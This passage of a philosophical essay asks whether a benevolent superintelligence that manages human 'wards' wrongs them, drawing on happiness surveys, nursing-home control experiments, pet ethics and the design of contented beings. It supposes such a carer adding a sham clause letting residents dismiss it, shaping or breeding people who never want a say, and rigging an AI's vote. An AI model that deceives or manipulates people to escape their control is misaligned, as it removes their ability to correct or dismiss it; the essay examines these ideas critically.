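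These predictions come from regression, a method that finds the formula that best predicts one quantity from several others. A coefficient in the formula is how much the prediction rises when one factor goes up by one unit and the others stay the same. For freedom it is 1.546, and one unit is the difference between a country where nobody is satisfied with their freedom and one where everybody is. No two real countries are that far apart, so smaller differences are easier to grasp.

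| Difference between two countries that are equal on the other five factors | Predicted difference on the ladder |
| --- | --- |
| 10 in 100 more people are satisfied with their freedom | 0.15 |
| 10 in 100 more people have someone to count on | 0.28 |
| Average income is twice as high | 0.21 |
| People can expect five more years of healthy life | 0.18 |

The estimate for freedom is uncertain, since anything from about 0.10 to 0.21 would fit the data well, but it is fairly large. If 90 people in 100 were satisfied with their freedom in one country and only 40 in another, the second country would need about thirteen times the first one's income to make up the difference. A superintelligence might manage that. But formulas like this work only near the data they come from. For example, by this formula a thousand years of healthy life would put Ruth more than thirty points up a ten-point ladder.

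The coefficient helps us predict which of two countries is happier if we know how their people feel about their freedom, but it doesn't show what would happen to either country if somebody took that freedom away. Similarly, choir members probably sing better than their neighbours, but that is partly because people with good voices join choirs.

Cheerfulness might play the same part here, since a cheerful person may say she is satisfied with her freedom, her job and her life simply because she is cheerful. Helliwell and colleagues tested this by splitting each country's respondents at random into two halves and using one half's answers about freedom and three other factors to predict the other half's position on the ladder. The coefficients fell by less than 6 per cent. So individual cheerfulness doesn't explain the result, though a good mood shared by the whole country would affect both halves.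 Lasting national differences in mood probably don't explain it either, because the results were similar when the team allowed for each country's usual level.

Helliwell's team warns that happiness may also make people feel freer, because happier people cope better with their lives. When the team added people's emotions to the formula, the coefficient for freedom fell from 1.546 to 0.734. They think this suggests that freedom improves lives largely by giving people more laughter, enjoyment and interest. If that is right, a carer could make up for some lost freedom by providing these directly.

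### Different people, different answers

People in different cultures talk about their lives differently, which makes survey averages hard to compare. In a study that Fischer and Boer cite, more than 98 per cent of Americans' descriptions of happiness were positive, compared with 67 per cent of Japanese students'. If Westerners are both more individualistic and readier to call themselves happy, surveys will link individualism with happiness even if neither causes the other. This is why Fischer and Boer chose questionnaires about symptoms such as poor sleep. Sen's doubts about satisfaction data apply to these questionnaires too, since people who have learned to expect little may report little wrong.

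Earlier comparisons of countries disagreed. A 1995 study of 55 nations found that individualism was correlated with well-being whatever else the researchers allowed for. A 1998 study found that the link disappeared after allowing for income, but held among rich countries alone. Ruth's town is rich, so the 1998 result is a problem for the welfarist even if the 1995 result is wrong.

None of these surveys asked people whether they could dismiss whoever makes the larger decisions. The closest evidence comes from countries where people can't. In Helliwell's ranking the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and the United States are 21st, 22nd and 23rd, each with an average of 6.82. The two Gulf states are monarchies whose residents cannot vote the rulers out. Some residents may be careful about what they tell an interviewer, and many in the Emirates are foreigners who moved there by choice. Still,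 the figures count against the view that people without political control are bound to be miserable. But residents of both countries usually choose their own homes and jobs, so they have more in common with Nora than with Ruth.

In 2000 the economists Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer reported that, in a survey of about 6,000 Swiss residents, people were happier in cantons where citizens could more easily force a vote on a law. The difference was smaller among foreigners, who lived under the same laws but couldn't vote on them. This suggests that people value having a say as well as the good laws that may result from it. But in 2008 David Dorn and his colleagues found that the link was not robust in newer data once they accounted for language differences between the cantons.

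### Two floors of a nursing home

Unlike surveys, experiments can show whether control affects contentment, because the researchers decide who gets control. The best-known one, published by Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin in 1976, took place at Arden House, a nursing home in Connecticut.

The home's administrator gave a talk on each of two floors. He told the 47 residents on one floor that they were responsible for their own lives in the home, could arrange their rooms as they liked and should tell the staff what they wanted changed. Each could choose a plant to look after, and could see a film on Thursday or Friday. He told the 44 on the other floor that the staff felt responsible for making them happy. They also got plants, but the nurses watered them, and the staff decided which night each resident would see the film.

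Three weeks later, 48 per cent of the first group said they felt happier, compared with 25 per cent of the second. Nurses who did not know about the experiment judged that 93 per cent of the first group had improved and 71 per cent of the second had got worse. The second group's floor had much in common with a kind carer's town, because the people in charge meant well, promised happiness and spared everyone trouble.

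Rodin and Langer went back eighteen months later. Seven of the 47 (15 per cent) had died, compared with 13 of the 44 (30 per cent). They reported that this difference was highly significant, with a test statistic of 3.14, which chance alone would produce about once in 600 such comparisons. In 1978 the journal corrected the statistic to 1.74, which chance would produce about once in twelve. The difference therefore fell short of the usual standard of once in twenty, though people still repeat the story that a house plant halved the death rate.

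The rest of the findings have problems too. Langer and Rodin compared one floor with another instead of assigning residents to groups individually, and the floors may have differed in their nurses, friendships or flu cases that winter. Residents on one floor also got several things at once, including a plant to care for, a choice of film night and a speech that treated them as capable adults, so it is unclear which of these helped. The psychologist James Coyne, who re-examined the study in 2014, thought it far too weak to deserve its fame.

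### Visits on request

Richard Schulz also published an experiment in 1976, smaller than Langer and Rodin's but better designed. He randomly divided about forty residents of a retirement home into four groups. For two months, students visited three of the groups. Residents in one group decided when the students came and how long they stayed. Those in another had no say in the visits but knew the times in advance, and in the third the students came unannounced. The fourth group had no visits.

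Residents who controlled the visits were healthier, more active and more hopeful than those who had surprise visits or none. So were residents who had no control but knew when to expect a student, and Schulz found no significant difference between them and the residents who had control. He concluded that predictability alone might explain the benefit, but with about ten people in each group, he could easily have missed a modest advantage for control. If he was right, a carer could get the same result by telling people the schedule without giving them control over it.

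Schulz and Barbara Hanusa followed up with these residents 24, 30 and 42 months after the study. The two groups that had done well had declined sharply once the visits stopped, while the others had not. Schulz and Hanusa discussed the ethics of starting and then ending such a program. Their result suggests that having a little control for a while can be worse than having none, but the samples were by then very small, so this is a possible risk rather than an established effect.

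This suggests that a carer that let a town run its own school for five years and then took the school back might leave people worse off than if it had never offered. The generation that hands over power to a carer is in a similar position because its members remember what they used to decide, so Ruth's grandmother Edith would be at more risk than Ruth.

The residents who chose their visiting hours could do so only for as long as the researchers kept the visits going. Similarly, the wards in Nora's town can refuse a house only for as long as the superintelligence lets them. Republicans and welfarists disagree about whether such control is worth having, but losing it evidently hurt the residents.

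### When nothing goes wrong

People with little control over their lives usually fare badly as a result. Their bosses change their shifts overnight, or their landlords won't mend the roof. We should expect them to be unhappy even if nobody cared about control for its own sake. A good carer would mend the roof before anyone asked, so the survey results may greatly overstate how much its wards would suffer.

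The same problem affects studies of how much freedom people have. *Economic Freedom, Individual Perceptions of Life Control, and Life Satisfaction* links countries' economic freedom to both felt control and satisfaction. This suggests that people's sense of control partly reflects the conditions they live under, not just their temperament. But people in economically free countries can use that freedom to find better jobs. Nobody has studied people who lack freedom but already have everything it would get them.

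Laboratory experiments give more direct evidence. In 2014 the economists Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz had people choose between making a decision themselves and handing it to a partner. On average, people handed it over only if doing so paid noticeably more, by a margin too large for risk to explain. So they valued control for more than its results. The experiment doesn't show how long this preference would last. People may hold on to decisions just because they already have them, like the students who kept their mugs. If so, that reason for wanting control would not apply to wards who had never had it.

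### Buttons that do nothing

In the late 1960s David Glass and Jerome Singer exposed people to bursts of loud noise while they worked. Some had a button that would stop the noise, though the researchers asked them not to press it unless they had to, and most never did. Afterwards, the people with a button spent longer on unsolvable puzzles and made fewer proofreading mistakes than people who had heard the same noise without one. This seems at first to support critics of wardship. Citizens who could dismiss their carer might be calmer than wards, even if they never did so, because they would know they could.

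In 1970 James Geer, Gerald Davison and Robert Gatchel ran a similar experiment using false information. People received a series of six-second electric shocks and pressed a switch as soon as they felt each one. The researchers then told half of them that they could shorten the shocks by reacting fast enough. In fact every shock in the next series lasted three seconds, however fast anyone reacted. The people who thought they had shortened the shocks showed fewer signs of stress in the electrical activity of their skin, although they had no more control than the others.

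So people can take comfort in a power they never use, even one that doesn't exist. A carer that wanted the benefits of Glass and Singer's button could add a clause to the town's constitution saying that residents can dismiss the carer, knowing that the clause would never work. Most people would call this a fraud, but a strict welfarist would have trouble objecting to it as long as nobody ever found out.

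An honest carer has fewer options, but it has some. At Arden House the residents had a plant, a film night and the sense that somebody would listen to their complaints, while the administrator went on running the home. If these were enough to make them happier, Ruth's violins, choir and supper guests may do the same for her. She could sincerely tell Gallup that she is satisfied with her freedom to choose what she does with her life, and Helliwell's team would count her as free. Their formula would predict that a town of people like her is happy. The figures can't distinguish Ruth, who has few choices and doesn't miss the rest, from somebody who has many.

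Surveys handle Tom's case well. When the carer refused him a council, he learned how much control he had. If someone had surveyed him that week, he would probably have reported little freedom and a low place on the ladder. A carer can avoid producing people like Tom by ensuring that few of its wards ever want something it would refuse.

### Who gains from this evidence

Steve Wozniak guessed that people want somebody to take care of them all the time. The evidence counts against his guess, at least if being taken care of means having everything done for you. On the second floor at Arden House, three residents in four were no happier after the staff took responsibility for making them happy. The surveys, despite their faults, also count against his guess. Many people would probably be bored or resentful if a superintelligence simply supplied them with whatever was good for them, so welfarists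 can't assume that wards would be content without further effort by the carer.

But the carer could use the same studies to keep its wards content. It could leave them hundreds of real decisions, keep to a timetable, never take back what it had given, and space out its larger refusals. Nothing in the research shows that people treated like this would be unhappy. So critics can't rely on it to argue, on the welfarist's own terms, that wards would suffer. If the carer can produce both contentment and a feeling of control, a survey that found plenty of both would not answer the critics' other objections.

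Honest methods might not keep everyone content. Leaving people real decisions makes them less like wards, and some might stay content only while they believed they could dismiss the carer. The carer would then have to either lie to them or give up its position. No study shows how many people are like that. Tom has been fairly cheerful since he stopped asking, and the averages from Saudi Arabia and the Emirates also suggest that it isn't everyone.

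## Are well-kept pets wronged?

No human has been raised under a superintelligence's care, but humans keep other animals in a similar way, and many of those animals seem content. More than half of the world's people live in a household with a pet, according to figures cited in Healey and Pepper's *Pets, Power and Legitimacy* (2025). In Britain, dogs and cats outnumber children by about three to two.

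Suppose Ruth has a spaniel called Pip. She decides what he eats, when he goes out, whether he fathers puppies and, one day, when the vet puts him down. That makes him her ward, much as she is the carer's. He sleeps under the workbench, gets two walks a day and is plainly happy. A welfarist may ask how the carer wrongs Ruth if Ruth doesn't wrong Pip. But philosophers disagree about whether she wrongs him, and we would need a further premise to draw a conclusion about Ruth from either answer.

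### A dog and a kindly kept slave

Cochrane (2009), in *Do animals have an interest in liberty?*, defends people like Ruth. He takes an interest to be a component of well-being, so an animal has an interest in liberty itself only if being free improves its well-being, apart from anything else that freedom brings.

Cochrane thinks humans do have such an interest. In the film *The Truman Show*, Truman has a pleasant life and a loving wife, and doesn't know that she is an actor in a television programme about him. Most people think he would be better off knowing, even if it made him less happy. Cochrane also imagines an enslaved woman raised to want only to serve her master. She gets what she wants, yet most people think she would be better off free. Cochrane explains these judgements by arguing that nearly all adults can frame, revise and pursue their own idea of a good life, and that other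 people have decided what Truman and the woman can do with this ability.

Most animals don't seem to have the human ability to reflect on their desires. A dog acts on his desires, but there is little sign that he can ask himself whether they are worth having. A pet with a good owner can pursue food, company and exercise without being free, whereas a slave with a kind master still can't choose and lead her own life. Cochrane concludes that keeping a dog doesn't in itself harm him. Pip would suffer if Ruth chained him up in a yard, but from boredom and loneliness. Cochrane would outlaw keeping chimpanzees and dolphins, in case they can reflect on their desires as humans do.

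This argument defends the carer only if wards can't reflect on their own ends or if that ability doesn't matter. Ruth doesn't lose the ability just because the carer is cleverer. If it withered from lack of use, as Mill feared, that loss would itself harm her. Anyone who says the ability doesn't matter must either find another explanation of what is wrong with Truman's life or accept that nothing is wrong with it.

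Cochrane's case against keeping humans has a weakness, though. He says that people can't exercise this ability without freedom, which for him includes not being at anybody's mercy. That is clearly true of the slave, but Nora, who can refuse a house or leave town, can frame, revise and pursue almost any plan she likes, even though her carer could stop her if it chose to. So he gives us a good reason to object to Ruth's carer and a weaker one to object to Nora's. He would also let Edith hand over some of her decisions, because he thinks that autonomous people may choose to live with interference, a choice Ruth never made.

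### A dog's own sort of life

Other philosophers judge an animal's life by what is natural for its kind. On this view, it is good for kangaroos to roam, mate and rear their young as kangaroos do. Cochrane answers that this confuses being a good specimen with faring well. Stags naturally fight over mates, but the losers often get painful and dangerous wounds. He adds that hunting might make him a purer example of a human, but he has no wish to hunt.

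The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard connects an animal's good to its nature, but she partly avoids this objection because she thinks the good has to be something the animal experiences. *Book Symposium*, a discussion of the political theory of animal rights, quotes a passage in which she holds that humans have a welfare because they are animals, not because they are persons. Any creature with a good of this kind therefore deserves regard for its own sake, and Pip's good counts even though he can't reason about it.

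Korsgaard has suggested that we should treat animals only in ways they would plausibly agree to if they could. The treatment should be fair to them and let them live something like their own sort of life. She thinks keeping animals for company might meet this standard if their living conditions are right, and Pip's probably are.

We could extend this to Ruth only if a managed life were something like a human's own sort of life. Korsgaard holds that humans, unlike other animals, can ask whether an impulse gives them a reason to act, so a human's own sort of life presumably includes settling that question for oneself. Ruth does this every day in her workshop, though not when the carer tells her to move. A simpler difference is that we have to guess what Pip would agree to, while Ruth can tell us. Her carer asks her, but it doesn't need her agreement.

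### The last two dogs

Gary Francione, an American law professor, thinks people should stop breeding dogs like Pip. In his online essay *Pets* (Abolitionist Approach, 2012), he objects that pets are property, so their owners ultimately decide what they are worth. Cochrane (2009) replies in *Ownership and justice for animals* that owners never have absolute control over what they own, so people could own animals and still respect their rights. But Francione's objection doesn't depend on property, because he thinks we should stop breeding dogs even if the law gave them a status close to that of children.

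Francione argues that dogs depend on us for everything important in their lives, including when they eat and whether anyone is kind to them. Children do too, but most of them grow up. Dogs stay forever in a "netherworld of vulnerability", surrounded by dangers they don't really understand, and people have bred them to be compliant. Francione lives with five rescued dogs and encourages other people to adopt. He would therefore not let dogs breed, even if only two were left in the universe and he could guarantee all their descendants a home as loving as his.

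Francione's argument applies to Ruth if lifelong dependence on someone more powerful is wrong in itself. In one way it fits her better than Pip, because she could have outgrown her dependence. But this premise is too broad, because it also seems to condemn Hannah's reliance on an assistant she can replace. Francione would end the relationship between people and dogs by breeding no more dogs. Nobody would want the same remedy for humans, but people could avoid becoming wards by not building the carer.

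Healey and Pepper also want to abolish pet keeping, but they object to the power owners have over pets. They argue that pets have three complaints against this power that nobody can answer.

The first concerns the reasons for the power. Most people get a dog because they want one. Healey and Pepper argue that if one party has much more power than another, only the weaker party's interests can justify it. Parents may enjoy being in charge of their children, but their enjoyment can't be part of the justification. A benevolent carer comes closer to meeting this condition than Ruth, who bought Pip because she was lonely in the workshop.

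Ruth might say that Pip needs someone to look after him. Healey and Pepper answer with a story about Anna, who pushes a child into a pond because she loves giving orders and knows that only she can direct the rescue. The bystanders have to obey her to save the child, but her power over them isn't legitimate, since she is to blame for the emergency. Similarly, dogs need us to run their lives because people go on breeding animals that can't run their own. No living owner started the breeding, but Healey and Pepper think people who keep an institution going share responsibility for it.

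The carer did not make the streets of Edith's town dangerous, so at the handover it was not like Anna. Fifty years later it might argue that it can't give power back because nobody in the town knows how to run a council. It would then be much more like her, because it decided what the schools taught.

The second complaint is a reply to Cochrane. Healey and Pepper deny that only creatures with life plans have an interest in controlling their own lives. Adults have a right to eat a third chocolate bar or drink another beer, though such choices are often unwise and rarely part of a life plan. Following the philosopher Seana Shiffrin, they think this right protects a more basic interest in controlling one's own body and experience. A dog has that interest too when his owner yanks on the lead. *Animals Do Have an Interest in Liberty*, a republican reply to Cochrane, likewise holds that being capable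 of agency is enough to have an interest in liberty.

If this is right, a carer could not avoid the complaint by raising people who had lost the ability to reflect on their lives, because Pip never had that ability and still has the complaint. It is less clear how serious the complaint would be in Ruth's case. She has far more control than Pip, since she chooses when to eat and where to go in the evenings, but being moved out of one's house is more serious than being refused a beer.

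The last complaint is about the risk that owners will misunderstand what their pets need, ignore it, or put their own wishes first. Pets can't get food or shelter from anyone else, and their owners can withhold either. Ruth depends on her carer in much the same way. This complaint would not apply to a perfectly reliable carer, but the people deciding whether to build one could not be sure it would be reliable.

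### Bill and Lou

In their 2011 book *Zoopolis*, the Canadian political philosophers Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka argue that humans tyrannise over domesticated animals, but they don't want the animals to die out. In a later lecture, *Animals and the Frontiers of Citizenship*, Kymlicka and Donaldson (2014) compare these animals to a caste. Humans took them out of the wild, bred them to be dependent, and left them with nowhere else to go. When a society has brought people in as slaves, justice requires it to accept their descendants as full members, usually through citizenship, rather than send them away.

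Kymlicka and Donaldson's example is a pair of oxen, Bill and Lou, who ploughed the fields of Green Mountain College in Vermont for ten years. When Lou injured his leg, Bill wouldn't work with another partner. The college decided to serve them as hamburgers, and turned down a sanctuary that offered to take them for free. Abolitionists thought the oxen should never have worked there. Kymlicka and Donaldson think the oxen could have been members of a just community, with safe work, health care and a retirement. In return, animal citizens would have duties, such as behaving civilly and doing work that suited them.

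Citizens also have a say, which is harder to give to an ox. In GBS Schweiz's interview *Will Kymlicka on Animal Co-Citizens*, Kymlicka points to "dependent agency" and other models developed for children and for adults with cognitive disabilities. Broadly, someone helps the person work out and express what she wants. *Political Animals*, by Donaldson and Kymlicka, describes sanctuaries for former farm animals where the keepers do something similar. They watch where the animals go and whom they spend time with, and may then build a larger pond or plant more trees. Donaldson and Kymlicka also want animals to be able to leave human society once they can do so safely.

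Critics doubt that animals can be citizens in the full sense, since an ox has no idea of a law or of himself as anyone's equal. A contributor to GLOBALCIT's *Political Animals* asks whether humans have to treat animals as political equals as well as moral ones. These doubts don't apply to Ruth, who knows what a vote is. Donaldson and Kymlicka's argument applies to her if a carer that raises children in a society it runs owes them at least as much as we owe oxen, and it is hard to deny that it does.

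The sanctuaries are a poor model for Ruth, though, because the keepers can still refuse to build the pond, and her carer already listens and responds much as they do. The keepers have an excuse, because nobody knows how to give an ox the final say about a pond. The carer could use the same excuse only if humans were as unable to share in its decisions as oxen are to share in a college's. Donaldson and Kymlicka propose practising politics with animals on a scale that suits them, face to face and about the places where they live. Humans can do at least that much, so the carer has no such excuse for keeping the final say on the school or the choir's hall.

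### Asking the hens

Welfare scientists can find out more directly what animals want by letting them choose. In 1965 a British government committee recommended floors of heavy wire for hens' cages because it assumed that thin mesh hurt their feet. When two researchers offered hens both floors in 1973, the hens preferred the thin mesh. Scientists can also measure how much an animal wants something by making it push a heavier door or press a lever more often to get it. An animal that keeps working for something as the required effort increases probably cares a good deal about it.

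Animals may simply prefer what they grew up with. In the 1970s, Marian Dawkins, a zoologist at Oxford, let hens choose between a battery cage and an outdoor run. Hens that were used to the run chose it straight away. Hens that had lived in cages tended to choose the cage at first, but came to prefer the run after a few short spells outside.

If Dawkins had tested the caged hens only once, she might have concluded that they liked cages. Ruth's "I don't mind" is like their first choice. We can't assume that she would change her mind as they did, and self-government takes longer to appreciate than grass. But the hens' first choice shows that a creature that knows only one kind of life may, even without being deceived, choose it over one that it would come to like better.

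Dawkins decided what the hens could choose between in these tests, and no researcher can offer a hen the power to dismiss the farmer. Animals may also want what is bad for them, like the dogs Cochrane mentions who would eat until they were ill. Dawkins later proposed judging animals' welfare by whether they are healthy and have what they want. But breeders can affect whether animals have what they want by changing what they want.

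### Breeding for contentment

In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding farmed foxes, selecting those that were tamest with people. Forty years later, his colleague Lyudmila Trut reported that some cubs in the sixth generation had already whimpered for attention and licked the researchers, and that by the time of her report 70 to 80 per cent of the foxes were this friendly. These foxes were born wanting company, without anyone having broken their spirits.

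In 2008 the philosopher Paul Thompson discussed a more disturbing case. Some chickens are blind because of a genetic mutation, and they seem to suffer less than sighted birds when farmers crowd them together. If farmers are going to keep crowding their hens, switching to blind ones might reduce suffering without taking away any hen's sight. Most people still find the idea repugnant, and Thompson saw that the hens' welfare doesn't easily explain why. Part of the reason may be that the farmer would be altering the hens to avoid altering the sheds. We could make a similar complaint about a carer that, to avoid giving people a say, produced people who didn't want one.

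Suppose the carer starts choosing which embryos will be born and always picks those likely to be placid about authority. Five generations after Ruth, Iris is born, who would probably not want a council however she had been raised. If the carer had chosen differently, someone else would exist instead of her.

Petersen (2007), in *The ethics of robot servitude*, defends something close to this when he asks whether we may build robots as intelligent as ourselves who want, by design, to do work we dislike. A retriever loves fetching, and nobody wrongs her by throwing a stick. Petersen thinks it still wouldn't be obviously wrong to let her fetch if we could make her as clever as a person without changing what she loves. Likewise, a robot that longs to do laundry might be glad to find a full basket at your house.

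Petersen defends this only for creatures designed from scratch. He says it is clearly wrong to give an existing person servile desires against her will, or to engineer her into a less fulfilling life than she would have had. Tom therefore has a complaint if the carer set out to change his mind. Ruth may have one too, because she was once a baby who could have grown up differently. Iris is the only one of the three whom his defence clearly covers.

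The usual objection is that by the same reasoning we could design humans to enjoy drudgery. Petersen also feels that this would be wrong but can't find a good explanation why. A Kantian has to say either that the designed person is autonomous, in which case we respect her by letting her do what she wants, or that she isn't, in which case we violate no autonomy. A more natural objection is that she leads a poorer life than other people, like Mill's satisfied fool. But if the alternative was to create no one, nobody would have led a better life in her place, and Petersen doubts that the world is worse for containing one more contented fool. He admits that this reasoning leads towards what Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that a huge population whose lives are barely worth living could be better than ten billion people with excellent lives, and he has no solution to that problem.

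In *Against Designing "Safe" and "Aligned" AI Persons (Even If They're Happy)*, Schwitzgebel (2025) objects that such persons lack self-respect. His example is Klara, an artificial friend in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, who would gladly die to make a sick girl's life slightly better. He calls her creation an atrocity even though she is happy, because her makers built someone who can't value herself as anyone's equal. He contrasts her with Cam, who has cleaned the student cafeteria at Schwitzgebel's university since the 1980s and spends his weekends riding his motorcycle through the desert. Cam also serves other people, but he chose the job because it suited him and would leave if it stopped doing so.

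Unlike Klara, Iris doesn't put anyone else's interests above her own, and the carer serves her rather than the other way round. But Schwitzgebel also thinks that a person should be inclined to reconsider the values her makers gave her and to rebel if they oppress her. The carer has bred Iris to lack both inclinations, so she would not object even if it began to treat her badly. Adam Bales, another critic of Petersen, argues that designing willing servants would violate their autonomy. This objection fits Iris better because it doesn't depend on her undervaluing herself. Petersen could reply that Iris did not yet exist when the carer chose her embryo, so the choice could not have violated her autonomy.

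If the carer is conscious, Schwitzgebel's objection also applies to it, since its makers presumably designed it to want nothing more than to look after people. He would allow an exception if one such superintelligence were the only way to save humanity.

### Who could complain for Iris?

Iris can't say that the carer made her worse off, because otherwise she would never have existed. Schwitzgebel answers this kind of defence with the case of a couple who have a child on the understanding that they will give him nine happy years and then kill him painlessly, so they can spend the money on other things. The boy might rather have had nine years than none, but his parents still wrong him. So creating someone doesn't excuse whatever you do to him. But the parents kill the boy, whereas the carer may never do anything to Iris that she minds.

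Perhaps the carer has done something wrong without wronging her. Schwitzgebel mentions the philosopher Bartek Chomansky, who argues that people who create servile beings show the vice of manipulativeness. This criticism applies to the maker even if there is no victim. Welfarists who care about how good lives are, whoever lives them, can object too. If a self-governing person would have had a better life than Iris, they can say the carer should have chosen that embryo instead. But if placid people live happier lives, these welfarists should want the carer to go on producing them. Schwitzgebel concedes that a classical utilitarian would probably approve of a world full of happy slaves, and he sees no way to argue such a person out of it.

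Petersen limits his defence. A robot might reason its way out of loving laundry, as some priests reason their way out of wanting sex, and he says that forcing it to go on washing would then be slavery. So if Iris came to want a council, Petersen could not use her design to justify refusing her. If she can change her mind, the carer must be prepared to let her go, but a ward has no way to make it do so. If she can't, she is more like Pip, and Cochrane would say that being a ward doesn't in itself harm her. Healey and Pepper would say that it does, since they think it harms Pip.

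In an interview quoted by Effective Altruism Forum user rgb, the researcher Carl Shulman is less troubled than Schwitzgebel by beings with unfamiliar desires. He says a sheepdog needs to herd and it is cruel to stop him. Anyone who objects to the herding must therefore object to creating a dog with that need. Shulman suspects that humans call a concern for status and dignity a moral principle because evolution gave it to them. But he also warns that consent is easy to manufacture. A company could give an AI a vote but design the AI to vote as the company liked, which would make the AI's rights empty. The carer could likewise give Iris's generation the power to dismiss it, knowing they would never want to. They would no longer be wards, but the carer would have lost nothing.
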